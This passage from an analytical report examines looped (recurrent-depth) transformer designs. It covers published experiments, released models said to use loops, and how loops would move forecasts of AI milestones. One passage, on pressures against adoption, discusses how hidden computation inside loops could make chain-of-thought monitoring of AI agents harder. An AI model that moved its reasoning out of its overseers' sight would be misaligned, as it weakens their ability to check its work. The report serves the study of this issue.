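The large lead in the second row is less convincing than it looks, because the ordinary model may have trained poorly. This is the only row in which plain loops also beat the ordinary model. Zeitoun and colleagues used standard settings without tuning them for their design.

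The other two leads are small enough to depend on how the ordinary model's compute is split between model size and training text. In the first three rows, the ordinary model trained on about 50 tokens per parameter. Schwethelm and colleagues' constants imply that a larger ordinary model trained on less text would reach a loss about 0.01 nats lower with the same compute. That would erase most or all of Hyperloop's lead, unless Hyperloop also improved with a better split.

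In the last row, the smallest models train on eight times as much text, and Hyperloop's lead disappears. This is consistent with the Chinchilla law, because the number of parameters accounts for more of the remaining loss as text becomes plentiful, and Hyperloop has fewer parameters.

Compression also harms Hyperloop less than it harms plain looped models. When Zeitoun and colleagues rounded the weights of their largest models to four bits, perplexity rose by 0.11 for the ordinary model, 0.29 for the one with plain loops and 0.10 for Hyperloop. Hyperconnections can therefore largely prevent the extra damage that rounding does to plain looped models.

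*Block Recursive Transformers for Structured Parameter Sharing* (Marques, Cho and colleagues, 2026) changes only the order in which the layers repeat. A normal loop runs the whole shared stack and then starts again from the bottom. The block recursive model splits the stack in two and runs the first half twice, then the second half twice, so early and late layers can keep different roles.

A recursive model with about half the parameters of a 315-million-parameter ordinary model averaged 40.20% on five tests, against 39.74% for the ordinary one. A larger recursive model averaged 41.63%, against 41.68% for an ordinary model with 1.61 billion parameters. All four models trained on 20 billion tokens. The ordinary models used slightly more compute because they ran 32 and 24 layers, while the recursive ones ran 30 and 22.

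The tests are too hard to reveal much about models of this size. The smaller ordinary model scored 51% on a test with two options per question and 25% on one with four, which is no better than guessing. The results suggest that a developer can halve the parameters without an obvious loss of quality at this scale, but they aren't good evidence that the recursive model is better.

### Using fewer experts to pay for more loops

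Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LoopMoE* that the effect of looping is hard to isolate in dense models, because a dense model that loops more must either use more compute or have fewer parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can avoid this tradeoff by keeping all its experts and using fewer of them in each pass.

LOOM, a design by He and colleagues, uses this option. It scales updates as Loop-μP does, gives each loop its own routers, and mixes the original token vector back in at the start of each loop. It also keeps a running average of earlier attention outputs.

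The main test uses models with 700 million parameters in ten layers of 80 experts each, trained on 10 billion tokens. Per token, attention uses 6 units of compute in each layer and each active expert uses 3, where a unit is the width squared. With r loops and k active experts, each stored layer therefore uses r(6 + 3k) units per token.

| Loops | Active experts per layer | Cost | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
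| 1 (ordinary) | 26 | 84 | 18.36 |
| 2 | 12 | 84 | 17.37 |
| 3 | 8 | 90 | 16.91 |
| 4 | 5 | 84 | 16.58 |
| 5 | 4 | 90 | 16.54 |
| 6 | 3 | 90 | 16.57 |

With four loops, the layers use exactly as much compute as the ordinary model's, and the loss is 0.10 nats lower, which is a large improvement. The average score on seven common-sense tests improves less, from 38.8% to 39.5%.

But the ordinary model is an odd baseline, with only ten layers and a third of its experts active for every token. A better baseline would spread the same 800 experts over 40 distinct layers, with 20 in each and five active. It would match the four-loop version in depth, number of experts and compute per token, but have somewhat more attention weights. Without that comparison, the test shows that depth is a better use of compute than activating many experts at once, but not that the extra layers should share weights.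 There is also no one-loop version of LOOM, so some of the gain may come from its other changes.

SMELT, which matched total parameters, compute and KV cache more closely, found that two loops worked best.

LOOM's most striking result is a fall in perplexity from 9.62 to 7.77 in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but the models compared didn't use equal FLOPs. The better model ran its layers nine times and also received more weight updates, because the training procedure updates the weights after every three loops. At all three model sizes, the largest improvement came from going from three loops to six, which doubled the number of updates per batch. Gains from looping normally shrink with each loop, so the extra updates may explain part of this pattern.

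The result of one of the paper's checks is also hard to explain. In a three-loop model, updating after every three loops should be the same as normal training through the whole model, yet He and colleagues report perplexities of 18.27 and 26.63 for the two. The models in the equal-compute test were trained through all the loops at once, so differences in the number of updates don't affect that test.

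### Saving tokens without saving compute

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer*, report that their model needed 1.7 times fewer training tokens than an ordinary transformer to reach the ordinary model's final loss. Their model used about twice as much compute on each token.

The model, U-MoLT, has 38 layers and about 700 million parameters. Every pass starts from the token's original vector instead of the previous pass's result. The second pass uses attention to read keys and values computed from the first pass's results for earlier tokens. Only the first 19 layers feed information into the next pass, and the other 19 turn the result into a prediction.

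Zhu and colleagues trained U-MoLT and an ordinary model, OLMo3, on 400 billion tokens. U-MoLT finished with a loss of 2.553 nats, against 2.598 for OLMo3, and had already matched OLMo3's final loss after 232.8 billion tokens. Its full training run used 2.01 times the FLOPs, so reaching that point took

(232.8 / 400) × 2.01 ≈ 1.17

times as much compute as OLMo3's whole run. By this measure, U-MoLT is slightly less compute-efficient. The measure is a little unfair to it, though, because its learning rate was still high at that point. A run planned to end there would have lowered the rate and probably reached a better loss. Zhu and colleagues say that a proper equal-compute comparison needs a separate run ending at 198.9 billion tokens.

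The larger ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens as the smaller U-MoLT and, because it has just over twice the parameters, used about the same compute.

| Model | Parameters | Approximate training compute | Average perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3 | 700 million | 1× | 15.64 | 56.6% |
| U-MoLT | 700 million | 2× | 14.86 | 59.1% |
| OLMo3 | 1.5 billion | 2.1× | 13.86 | 61.2% |

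Doubling the parameters improved perplexity more than twice as much as adding the second loop did. The larger ordinary model was also more token-efficient, since it reached a lower loss on the same text.

U-MoLT's second loop adds compute in training but almost none in use. When the model generates a new token, the results for earlier tokens are already in memory, so the new token needs only one pass. In tests of a 113-million-parameter version, using one pass instead of two changed the loss by at most 0.0005 nats. Reading a 4,096-token prompt and generating 64 more tokens took 0.997 seconds, compared with 1.001 seconds for an ordinary model.

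U-MoLT could suit a developer who has already trained a small model on plenty of text and wants it to be cheap to run. OLMo3 had been trained on about 570 tokens per parameter. Based on Schwethelm and colleagues' constants, doubling its training text would lower the loss by only about 0.02 nats, less than half of U-MoLT's gain of 0.045. Zhu and colleagues have not yet shown that one-pass generation works as well in the 700-million-parameter version.

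### When text runs out before compute

Token efficiency matters more when a developer has spare compute but no new text. Gülbahar and colleagues studied this situation with models trained on 100 million words. They found that a recursive model with 124 million parameters learned grammar better than an ordinary model with 1.22 billion, but learned everyday concepts less well. They did not match compute between the two models.

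With the number of tokens fixed, the Chinchilla law always predicts a lower loss from more parameters, and separate layers always lower the loss more than shared ones if φ is below 1. The law therefore can't explain why the smaller model would do better at anything. But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models that were trained on most of their text only once. A developer with little text has to train the model on it many times, and a large model can then memorise the text instead of learning general patterns.

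A rough calculation suggests that this was a real risk. The 100 million words come to about 130 million tokens. If a model that has learned the language's general patterns well still has a loss of 3 nats, or 4.3 bits, per token, memorising the text exactly would take about a further 560 million bits. At the two bits per parameter that Ouro's developers measured, the larger model could store about 2.4 billion bits, enough to hold the text four times. The recursive model could store about 250 million bits, enough for less than half of the text.

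Loops let a developer use more compute without adding parameters. A recursive model has to apply the same weights at several depths, which favours rules that work in many contexts. Jolicoeur-Martineau gave a similar explanation for why TRM did better with two layers than with four.

Developers also have other ways to limit memorisation, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. To justify loops, they would need to show that a looped model beats a well-regularised ordinary model when both are trained on far more text. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, nearly 300,000 times as many as in this experiment.

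### The claim that depth improves the scaling exponent

The gains described so far are all at particular sizes. In *Computational depth is all you need*, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) of Q Labs make the stronger claim that deepening transformers in the right way gives an advantage that grows with compute. They report a compute multiplier of 1.6 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and project 3.1 at 10²⁶.

Vegesna and Dahal observe that frontier models still have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had in 2020. Instead of adding layers, developers have given models more steps by having them write out their reasoning. Vegesna and Dahal argue that this wastes information, because the model has to reduce a vector of about 100,000 bits to a token of about 17 bits at every step. More depth would let it keep working with the full vector.

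Their projection uses the power law given earlier, L − E = K·C^(−γ), with the same E for both designs. They fitted γ = 0.1112 to standard transformers and γ = 0.1168 to their own design. The multiplier therefore grows with the standard model's compute as

M ∝ C^(1 − 0.1112/0.1168) = C^0.048

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the multiplier by a factor of 10^0.048, or about 1.12. The six tenfold increases from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOPs raise it by a factor of 1.94, from 1.6 to 3.1.

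The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on a difference of only 5% between the exponents. The table shows what happens if each exponent is wrong by about 2% and the multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOPs stays at 1.6.

| Exponent, standard | Exponent, new design | Multiplier at 10²⁶ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1112 | 0.1168 | 3.1 |
| 0.1134 | 0.1145 | 1.8 |
| 0.1090 | 0.1191 | 5.2 |
| equal | equal | 1.6 |

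Errors of this size are easy to make in a fit that must hold over a millionfold increase in compute. The 1.6 multiplier is much better supported than the 3.1 multiplier. The claim also conflicts with earlier findings that changes to the transformer usually don't change the exponent, so it needs testing at larger budgets.

Even if the projection is right, it doesn't show that loops save compute, because neither of the two techniques behind it requires layers to share weights. Model growth starts training with a smaller model and adds layers partway through. This saves compute early on, when the model is learning simple patterns that don't need much depth. The other technique, a boundary operator, normalises the vector at intervals and adds back the output of an earlier block, which keeps later layers from drifting towards having no effect.

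Recursive models already use versions of both. Many feed the original input into every loop, and McLeish and colleagues saved compute by increasing the number of loops during training, a form of growth that adds no parameters. But the scaling laws fitted to looped models suggest that sharing weights doesn't improve the exponent by itself. The Q Labs result is therefore a reason to expect deeper models, with either shared or separate layers.

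## Released models reported to use loops

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model with downloadable weights, and GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, each run some or all of their layers twice, according to their Chinese developers. It is less certain that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best-known case, uses loops. A news report said it does, and OpenAI has since given an upper limit on its depth but has not described the design. None of the three developers has published a matching model without loops, so nobody else can measure how much the loops contribute.

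### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. According to the blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the publication likened the design to Huginn. In the Fortune article *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) writes that OpenAI used loops for "a portion" of the model. The closest thing to a confirmation is Kahn's paraphrase of OpenAI researchers, who said they had limited the use of loops to keep the model's written reasoning legible.

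Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, soon replied in public. In the statement, which Raschka quotes, he put the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4" and didn't mention loops. He promised more details later, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published them for either Astra or its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The account of training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and reinforcement learning but not the architecture. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI rules out "any architectural changes" as the main cause of one change in Astra's behaviour, but doesn't say whether there were any.

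### What the depth limit allows

The depth of a computation graph is the number of steps that must run in sequence, so for a transformer it roughly corresponds to effective depth. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, a round figure close to GPT-3's, Astra would run between 50 and 200 layers per token.

Many designs fit under 200. The table assumes ten opening layers, ten closing layers and a shared block that fills the rest. The last column gives the number of distinct layers that would perform equally well, calculated with the exponent of 0.46 that Schwethelm and colleagues measured.

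| Loops | Layers in the middle block | Layers stored | Layers run per token | Equivalent distinct layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 180 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 144 |
| 4 | 45 | 65 | 200 | 105 |
| 6 | 30 | 50 | 200 | 88 |

The exponent comes from much smaller models, so the numbers are rough, but a developer who wanted the best model under a fixed depth limit would use few loops or none.

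*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. If Astra loops its whole stack, three loops would allow at most 66 distinct layers and four would allow at most 50. If only part of the stack repeats, as Kahn's account suggests, the number of loops could be higher. Running 80 layers once and 30 four times, for example, also adds up to 200.

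Pachocki's statement is consistent with Astra being no deeper than GPT-4, or with it having up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 and no loops. Astra could also be up to four times as deep as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, if Sol were half as deep as GPT-4.

### A small change or a larger shift

Astra's scores don't show how much loops matter. Raschka reports that it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of puzzle-solving and generalisation, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, and credits its research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. To find out what loops added, OpenAI would have to train a second model with the same data, compute and reinforcement learning but no loops.

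Many other causes are possible. Raschka cites reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs for its models to practise using a computer, the kind of task where he finds Astra furthest ahead. Nvidia's chief executive has said that OpenAI trained Astra on about 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips.

Raschka thinks it "highly likely" that Astra uses loops, but he attributes most of its success to better training methods and data. In a shorter note, he calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak". He does think it saves compute, and his best evidence is *SMELT*, the closely matched comparison of mixture-of-experts models. Its fitted curves imply that looped models need 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss, in experiments on models with up to 54 billion non-embedding parameters.

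That is a compute multiplier of 1.07 to 1.22. Schwethelm and colleagues found a worse result for dense models, which needed about 1.3 times as much compute with two loops as without looping. The difference makes sense, because *SMELT*'s looped models have extra experts to replace the parameters lost in their narrower layers. A developer of large mixture-of-experts models could do the same. But this saving is far too small to explain a jump from 7.8% to 99.9% on a benchmark.

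People who see a larger shift focus mostly on what the design makes possible later. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, points out that Pachocki's statement would be true of a model whose number of loops is adjustable but currently set low. OpenAI could then raise the number with little or no extra training. Greenblatt also asks whether the design makes depth much easier to scale up in future models.

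Evidence from other looped models suggests that this would be difficult, since extra loops soon stopped helping Huginn and made Ouro worse. Later models have also used fewer loops than Huginn, which averaged 32. Ouro used four, and the models from Nanbeige and Zhipu used two. OpenAI could still have a better method.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, cited by OpenAI, suggest that without writing out its reasoning, Astra can also manage tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could. Earlier research cited in the blog post found that 1.3 times as many layers doubles this length. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about 2.4 times as many layers, which is consistent with Pachocki's statement if Sol was shallower than GPT-4. However, the post's author has little confidence in the exact figure and expects loops to help less than new layers. A better-trained ordinary model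 would also manage more in a single pass, so the increase is only weak evidence of loops.

### Nanbeige4.2-3B

The Nanbeige team at Boss Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment company, has been much more open. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes training a model with 3 billion non-embedding parameters on 28 trillion tokens. Training took about 10²⁴ FLOPs, counting both passes, or roughly twice the training compute of Ouro-2.6B.

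In the team's tests, a third pass brought only a marginal gain, slowed training considerably and made it less stable. Sharing the KV cache between the passes halved its size but lost some of the improvement, so the released model keeps both copies. Training with loops from the start worked much better than adding them to a finished model. The team reports that two passes retain about 75% of a standard transformer's "token efficiency", but it doesn't define the term, so the figure can't be converted into a compute multiplier.

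The table compares the new model, before fine-tuning, with the team's previous model and with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B.

| Benchmark | Nanbeige4-3B (no loops) | Nanbeige4.2-3B (two passes) | Gain | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.9 | 92.7 | 6.8 | 84.4 |
| BBH | 70.7 | 81.6 | 10.9 | 79.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 60.7 | 67.6 | 6.9 | 57.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.6 | 63.8 | 16.2 | 51.8 |
| SuperGPQA | 24.8 | 35.2 | 10.4 | 32.1 |
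| GPQA | 36.2 | 53.3 | 17.1 | 43.1 |

The two Nanbeige models have the same number of parameters, but the team also enlarged and improved the training data, adding more maths, code and synthetic questions and answers. The pattern of gains suggests that the data caused much of the improvement. The team classes the first three benchmarks as tests of reasoning and the last three as tests of knowledge. The two largest gains are in knowledge, whereas in controlled experiments loops helped reasoning more than recall. The comparison is imperfect because GSM8K had little room left to improve and the knowledge tests also require some reasoning.

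Nanbeige4.2-3B does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 6 billion parameters outside the embeddings, and about 50% more than Qwen3.5-4B. After fine-tuning, it beat Qwen3.5-9B and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on a range of agent tasks, but the team had also put a lot of effort into training it for such tasks.

### Zhipu and GLM-5.4

Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, published its interim results on 31 August 2026, the day before The Information's report. It summed up its strategy as "scaling deep while scaling up". *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* (可杨, 2026) reports that Zhipu used "scaling deep" to mean post-training, reinforcement learning and feedback from long tasks, although the phrase sounds like a reference to loops. On the results call, Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, separately listed "effective depth" as one of four factors that determine a model's ability.

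The broker Huatai Securities made the link to loops in a research note, summarised in 第一财经's *华泰证券：GPT-6 Astra发布，Loop Transformer或打开新Scaling路径* (2026). Huatai described effective depth as one of Zhipu's main directions for scaling and said the company had finished early experiments.

Zhipu announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November. The model runs a block of its layers twice with the same weights (Maier, 2026, *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*). Zhipu claims the model is about as intelligent as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but included no benchmark scores for it in the release.

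Loops alone are very unlikely to produce a gain that large. Even if the whole model repeated, a second pass would have to make each layer worth 2.7 to 4 layers for 750 billion parameters to perform like 2 to 3 trillion. With the exponent from Schwethelm and colleagues, a second pass makes each layer worth 1.38 layers, which would make GLM-5.4 perform like a model with about 1 trillion parameters. Even if repeating a layer were as good as adding a new one, the total would be only 1.5 trillion. This comparison is rough because the exponent comes from dense models and GLM-5.4's rivals differ in how well their developers trained them. If Zhipu's claim is true, most of the gain probably comes from training.

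Zhipu isn't treating loops as a replacement for parameters either. According to 中财网's *智谱GLM-5.4 Loop架构突破 参数不增性能跃升* (2026), a summary of brokers' notes, Zhipu planned a December release for a model with about 3 trillion parameters.

### How costlier tokens can make cheaper tasks

Kahn writes that loops reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, while Huatai Securities expects them to increase demand for computing power. Loops add arithmetic for each token, but they can reduce the computing power needed for a whole task if the model writes fewer tokens, or if a smaller model can do the work of a larger one.

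Suppose a developer takes an existing model and repeats half of its layers once. Each token now takes 1.5 times the arithmetic, so the model has to write a third fewer tokens to break even. If the task also includes a prompt, the reduction has to be larger, because the prompt doesn't get any shorter. With a 2,000-token prompt and an answer that used to take 8,000 tokens, the new answer can have at most

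10,000/1.5 − 2,000 ≈ 4,670 tokens,

which is 42% fewer. With an 8,000-token prompt and a 2,000-token answer, the looped model would use more arithmetic even if it wrote nothing. Prompts are cheaper to process than answers, though, because a chip can handle all their tokens in parallel.

According to the brokers' notes, GLM-5.4's outputs on difficult reasoning tests are 10% to 15% shorter. Even a 15% reduction offsets only 18% more arithmetic per token, or a second pass through less than a fifth of the layers. If the repeated block makes up a third of the model, each answer still takes about 13% more arithmetic than before. An early hands-on review, 钛媒体's *实测智谱GLM5.4｜雷霆大思考*, describes the model in its headline as thinking a lot and working slowly.

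Astra seems to need fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol. Raschka finds that it writes less to reach the same accuracy. The *GPT-6 Astra* announcement also reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. But more capable models often need fewer tokens whatever their architecture. GPT-5.6 Luna, which is smaller than Sol, uses 80% more tokens for similar performance, and Raschka doesn't attribute that difference to loops.

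A comment quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives the example of a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters that performs like an ordinary one with 10 trillion. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 14.5 terabytes instead of 20, so each copy needs fewer chips or leaves more memory for caches. But if the whole model runs twice for each token, it does 45% more arithmetic than the ordinary model.

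### Pressures for and against adoption

Limited data is one reason for developers to try loops. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, said on the results call that Chinese developers typically train on 30 to 50 trillion tokens, and that adding parameters brings limited gains at that scale. According to 钛媒体's *从数参数到算算力*, he had already argued that parameters only store knowledge and that FLOPs determine intelligence. Loops add FLOPs without adding parameters.

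However, each loop makes a model slower and more expensive to run, and Tang also said that Zhipu would limit the number of parameters its next model uses per token to keep it fast and affordable. Software is another obstacle. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found five bugs that stopped the released model from running on Apple computers with a standard software library. After he fixed them, the second pass still roughly doubled peak attention memory, which made the model unsuitable for agent tasks until he split prompt processing into chunks. Raschka notes that the published code for Ouro always runs every loop, even when the model's gate selects an earlier result, so users don't get the saving from stopping early.

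Worry about unreadable reasoning may also slow adoption. Developers monitor AI agents partly by reading their chains of thought, and a model that does more of its work inside loops might write less of it down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others told Kahn they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Pachocki replied that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that the difficulties ahead don't depend on changes in architecture. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has apparently already limited its use of loops because of this concern, but Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 less than three months later.

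## What loops would change in a forecast

On current evidence, adding loops to frontier models would move the forecast date of an AI milestone by a few months at most, and the simplest kind of loop would move it later. Many forecasters expect effective compute to grow roughly 15-fold a year, so a method that halves the compute needed for a given result brings the date forward by only about three months. Loops could cause larger errors in outside estimates of how much compute a model used, because the usual formula can miss more than half of it.

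### From a compute multiplier to a date

Suppose a milestone requires an amount E* of effective compute. Developers have E₀ today, and the amount grows by a factor of g each year, so they reach the milestone after T years, when E₀·g^T = E*. A method with a compute multiplier of k makes every FLOP count k times, and the condition becomes k·E₀·g^T′ = E*. Dividing one equation by the other gives the number of years saved:

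T − T′ = ln k / ln g

The size of the shift doesn't depend on the requirement or the starting point, so two forecasters who agree on k and g should move their dates by the same amount, even if one expects the milestone in 2028 and the other in 2040.

Vegesna and Dahal measured a multiplier of 1.6 for their deeper transformers and projected one of 3.1. Either could be used as k, although neither of their techniques requires shared weights. If only physical compute grows, at 5× a year, a milestone arrives 3.5 months earlier with k = 1.6 and 8.4 months earlier with k = 3.1. If algorithms also improve by 3× a year, g is 15 and the shifts shrink to 2.1 and 5.0 months.

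Other growth rates widen the range. Compute growth could slow to 2.5× a year, Epoch AI's rate for the computing power of newly sold chips. An Epoch AI newsletter gives a best guess of 10× a year for progress in algorithms and data together, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The table also includes the best multiplier from *SMELT*'s mixture-of-experts models (1.22) and the penalty for four plain loops, which need 1.7 times the compute of an ordinary model (k = 0.59).

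| Yearly growth | g | k = 1.22 | k = 1.6 | k = 3.1 | k = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 2.5×, no software progress | 2.5 | 2.6 months earlier | 6.2 earlier | 14.8 earlier | 6.9 later |
| Compute 5×, no software progress | 5 | 1.5 earlier | 3.5 earlier | 8.4 earlier | 4.0 later |
| Compute 2.5×, software 3× | 7.5 | 1.2 earlier | 2.8 earlier | 6.7 earlier | 3.2 later |
| Compute 5×, software 3× | 15 | 0.9 earlier | 2.1 earlier | 5.0 earlier | 2.4 later |
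| Compute 5×, software 10× | 50 | 0.6 earlier | 1.4 earlier | 3.5 earlier | 1.6 later |

The top two rows are for comparison, since nobody expects software progress to stop. A single gain saves less time when everything else improves faster.

The time saved depends on the growth rate around the date of the milestone, which may differ from today's. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, which can't lengthen much further. Once they stop lengthening, g would fall and each gain would save more time. AI systems that speed up research would raise g, so each gain would save less. The most detailed evidence of such a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR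 Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that capability scores at Anthropic have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when it includes other developers' models. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, a pace 1.9 times as fast makes ln g 1.9 times as large. A multiplier of 1.6 would then save 1.1 months instead of 2.1.

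Developers also have to train a new model before a better architecture helps them, and the training can take longer than the time the architecture saves. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its model in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The shifts are also small next to forecasters' own uncertainty. In the same update, one forecaster gives a 60% chance that an Automated Coder will arrive by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The probability rises by an average of a third of a percentage point per month between those dates, so moving the whole forecast five months earlier would raise the 2030 figure by only about two points.

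### When loops cost compute

The 2.4-month delay from four plain loops would happen only if developers used such loops despite the penalty. A company that cared only about training compute would leave them out, and its milestone date wouldn't change. Developers can adopt only the designs that work, so loops are more likely to bring a milestone forward than to delay it.

Some developers may accept a penalty in training to get a smaller file, better reasoning per written token or shorter answers. A forecast based on training compute alone would then overstate the delay. For developers of large mixture-of-experts models, *SMELT*'s multipliers of 1.07 to 1.22 are probably a better guide than the penalty, because they come from models of that kind. With g at 15, those multipliers would save 9 to 27 days.

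Forecasters who confuse saving parameters with saving compute can predict that loops would bring the milestone sooner when they would actually delay it. The four-loop model of Schwethelm and colleagues performs like an ordinary model with 1.4 times its parameters. Treating that 1.4 as a compute multiplier would put the milestone 1.5 months earlier, but the model's actual training compute implies a delay of 2.4 months. The same mistake with the claim that Ouro matches models up to three times its size would put the milestone nearly five months earlier.

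The multipliers also come from pretraining, while developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that recurrent designs become more practical as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of compute, and that this may be why OpenAI adopted one now. If so, k could be higher for a whole training run than for pretraining. But k could also be lower, because loops slow down text generation, which takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning.

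### When the gain grows with scale

If a new design has a better scaling exponent, k rises as developers train larger models. Let δ be the yearly increase in ln k. The number of years saved then also depends on T, the time until the milestone without the new design:

T − T′ = (ln k + δT) / (ln g + δ)

With Vegesna and Dahal's fitted exponents, k grows as the 0.05 power of compute. If compute grows 5× a year, k rises by about 8% a year, so δ is about 0.08. Starting from k = 3.1 and g = 15, a milestone that would otherwise be five years away comes 6.6 months earlier, and one ten years away comes 8.3 months earlier. A constant multiplier of 3.1 would save 5.0 months in both cases. Each additional year before the milestone adds only about 10 days to the time saved.

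In their 2025 podcast, Epoch AI's Sevilla and Edelman said they expected a training run to reach 10²⁹ FLOPs by the end of the decade. Extending Vegesna and Dahal's line to that budget gives a multiplier of about 4.3, but the line is based on experiments that used about a billionth as much compute.

A much larger difference in exponents would matter more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows as the 0.39 power of compute, so it nearly doubles each year if compute grows 5× a year. If a new design's advantage over today's transformers grew at the same rate, a milestone five years away would arrive 11 months sooner, even if the design had no advantage to begin with.

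Looped models show no sign of a growing gain. When Schwethelm and colleagues fitted one-loop and four-loop models separately, they found almost the same exponent for both. The case for a growing gain therefore depends on Vegesna and Dahal's work on depth, and developers could get that gain from ordinary layers.

### Whether the trend already includes loops

A forecaster who uses g = 15 already assumes that algorithms improve by 3× a year. If past progress came from inventions like loops, then loops are part of how that trend continues, and applying their multiplier separately would count them twice.

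At 3× a year, the trend already assumes a 1.6× invention every five months, or a 3.1× invention every year. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10×, the intervals are two and a half and six months. News of one such invention is therefore no reason to change a forecast. A forecaster should move the date only if inventions together add up to more than the trend predicts, and only by the excess. If s is the gain that the trend would have supplied anyway from inventions of the same kind, the shift is

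ln(k/s) / ln g

Estimating s is the hard part, because "algorithmic progress" combines several things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have raised training efficiency by less than 10× in total, or about 30% a year. It attributes much of the rest to better data, longer context windows and tuning for particular hardware. As a check, it breaks down the savings for nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the training cost, into roughly 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from hardware-specific tuning and 8× from better data.

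If this is right, an architectural gain of 1.6× is nearly two years' worth of architectural progress. If it arrived within a single year, when the trend would have supplied 1.3×, a little under half of the gain would be additional to the trend, and the milestone would come 0.9 months earlier instead of 2.1. For a gain of 3.1×, the shift would be 3.9 months instead of 5.0. The double-counting objection is therefore weaker for architecture than it first appears, because most of the trend may come from other sources. But the 30% is a rough guess, since the author wrote the post quickly and disclaims expertise in the subject.

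Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest a similar figure. The compute of notable models has grown by about 4.1× a year. At that rate, the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows by about 1.7× a year without any new invention. Ho and colleagues estimated total progress at 2.7× a year, which would leave about 1.6× a year for everything else.

This creates another way to count the same gain twice. A scaling law for transformers already reflects their better exponent, so a forecaster who starts from one should not add the 1.7× again as algorithmic progress. With only the remaining 1.6×, g would be about 8 instead of 15, and a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute would be 3.3 years away instead of 2.6. This delay of about nine months is larger than any of the shifts from loops at g = 15.

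Even a gain that is new when it arrives may not last. In the equation for algorithmic progress from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, better algorithms make further improvements harder to find. Suppose that algorithms would otherwise improve by 3× a year and that loops suddenly improve them by a factor of k. Solving the equation gives the advantage that remains after t years:

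[1 + (k^β − 1) · 3^(−βt)]^(1/β)

The constant β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, an initial advantage of 1.6× falls to 1.2× after one year and 1.07× after two, and a milestone two years away would come only about nine days earlier. In this model, loops are a discovery made early, and without them researchers would soon have found something else of similar value. If discovering loops did not make other discoveries harder, the full advantage would last.

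Forecasters can also count the same gain as both software and hardware. The blog post describes a company whose usable share of chip capacity falls from 60% to 40% after it buys more chips. If its engineers then restore the share to 60%, they might call this a 1.5× algorithmic gain, but anyone who assumed 60% throughout has already counted it as growth in compute. Forecasters could make the same mistake with loops. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* interprets the paper on Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion parameters, as showing a speed-up of about 30% from better use of memory bandwidth. With g at 15, that would save 1.2 months, and an analyst who counted it as both software and hardware would double the saving.

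### What would count as a break

The transformer, with Ho and colleagues' estimated multiplier of 7.2, is a useful comparison for an invention that departs from the trend. If an equally large and completely unexpected improvement appeared tomorrow, the formula would give a shift of just under nine months with g at 15.

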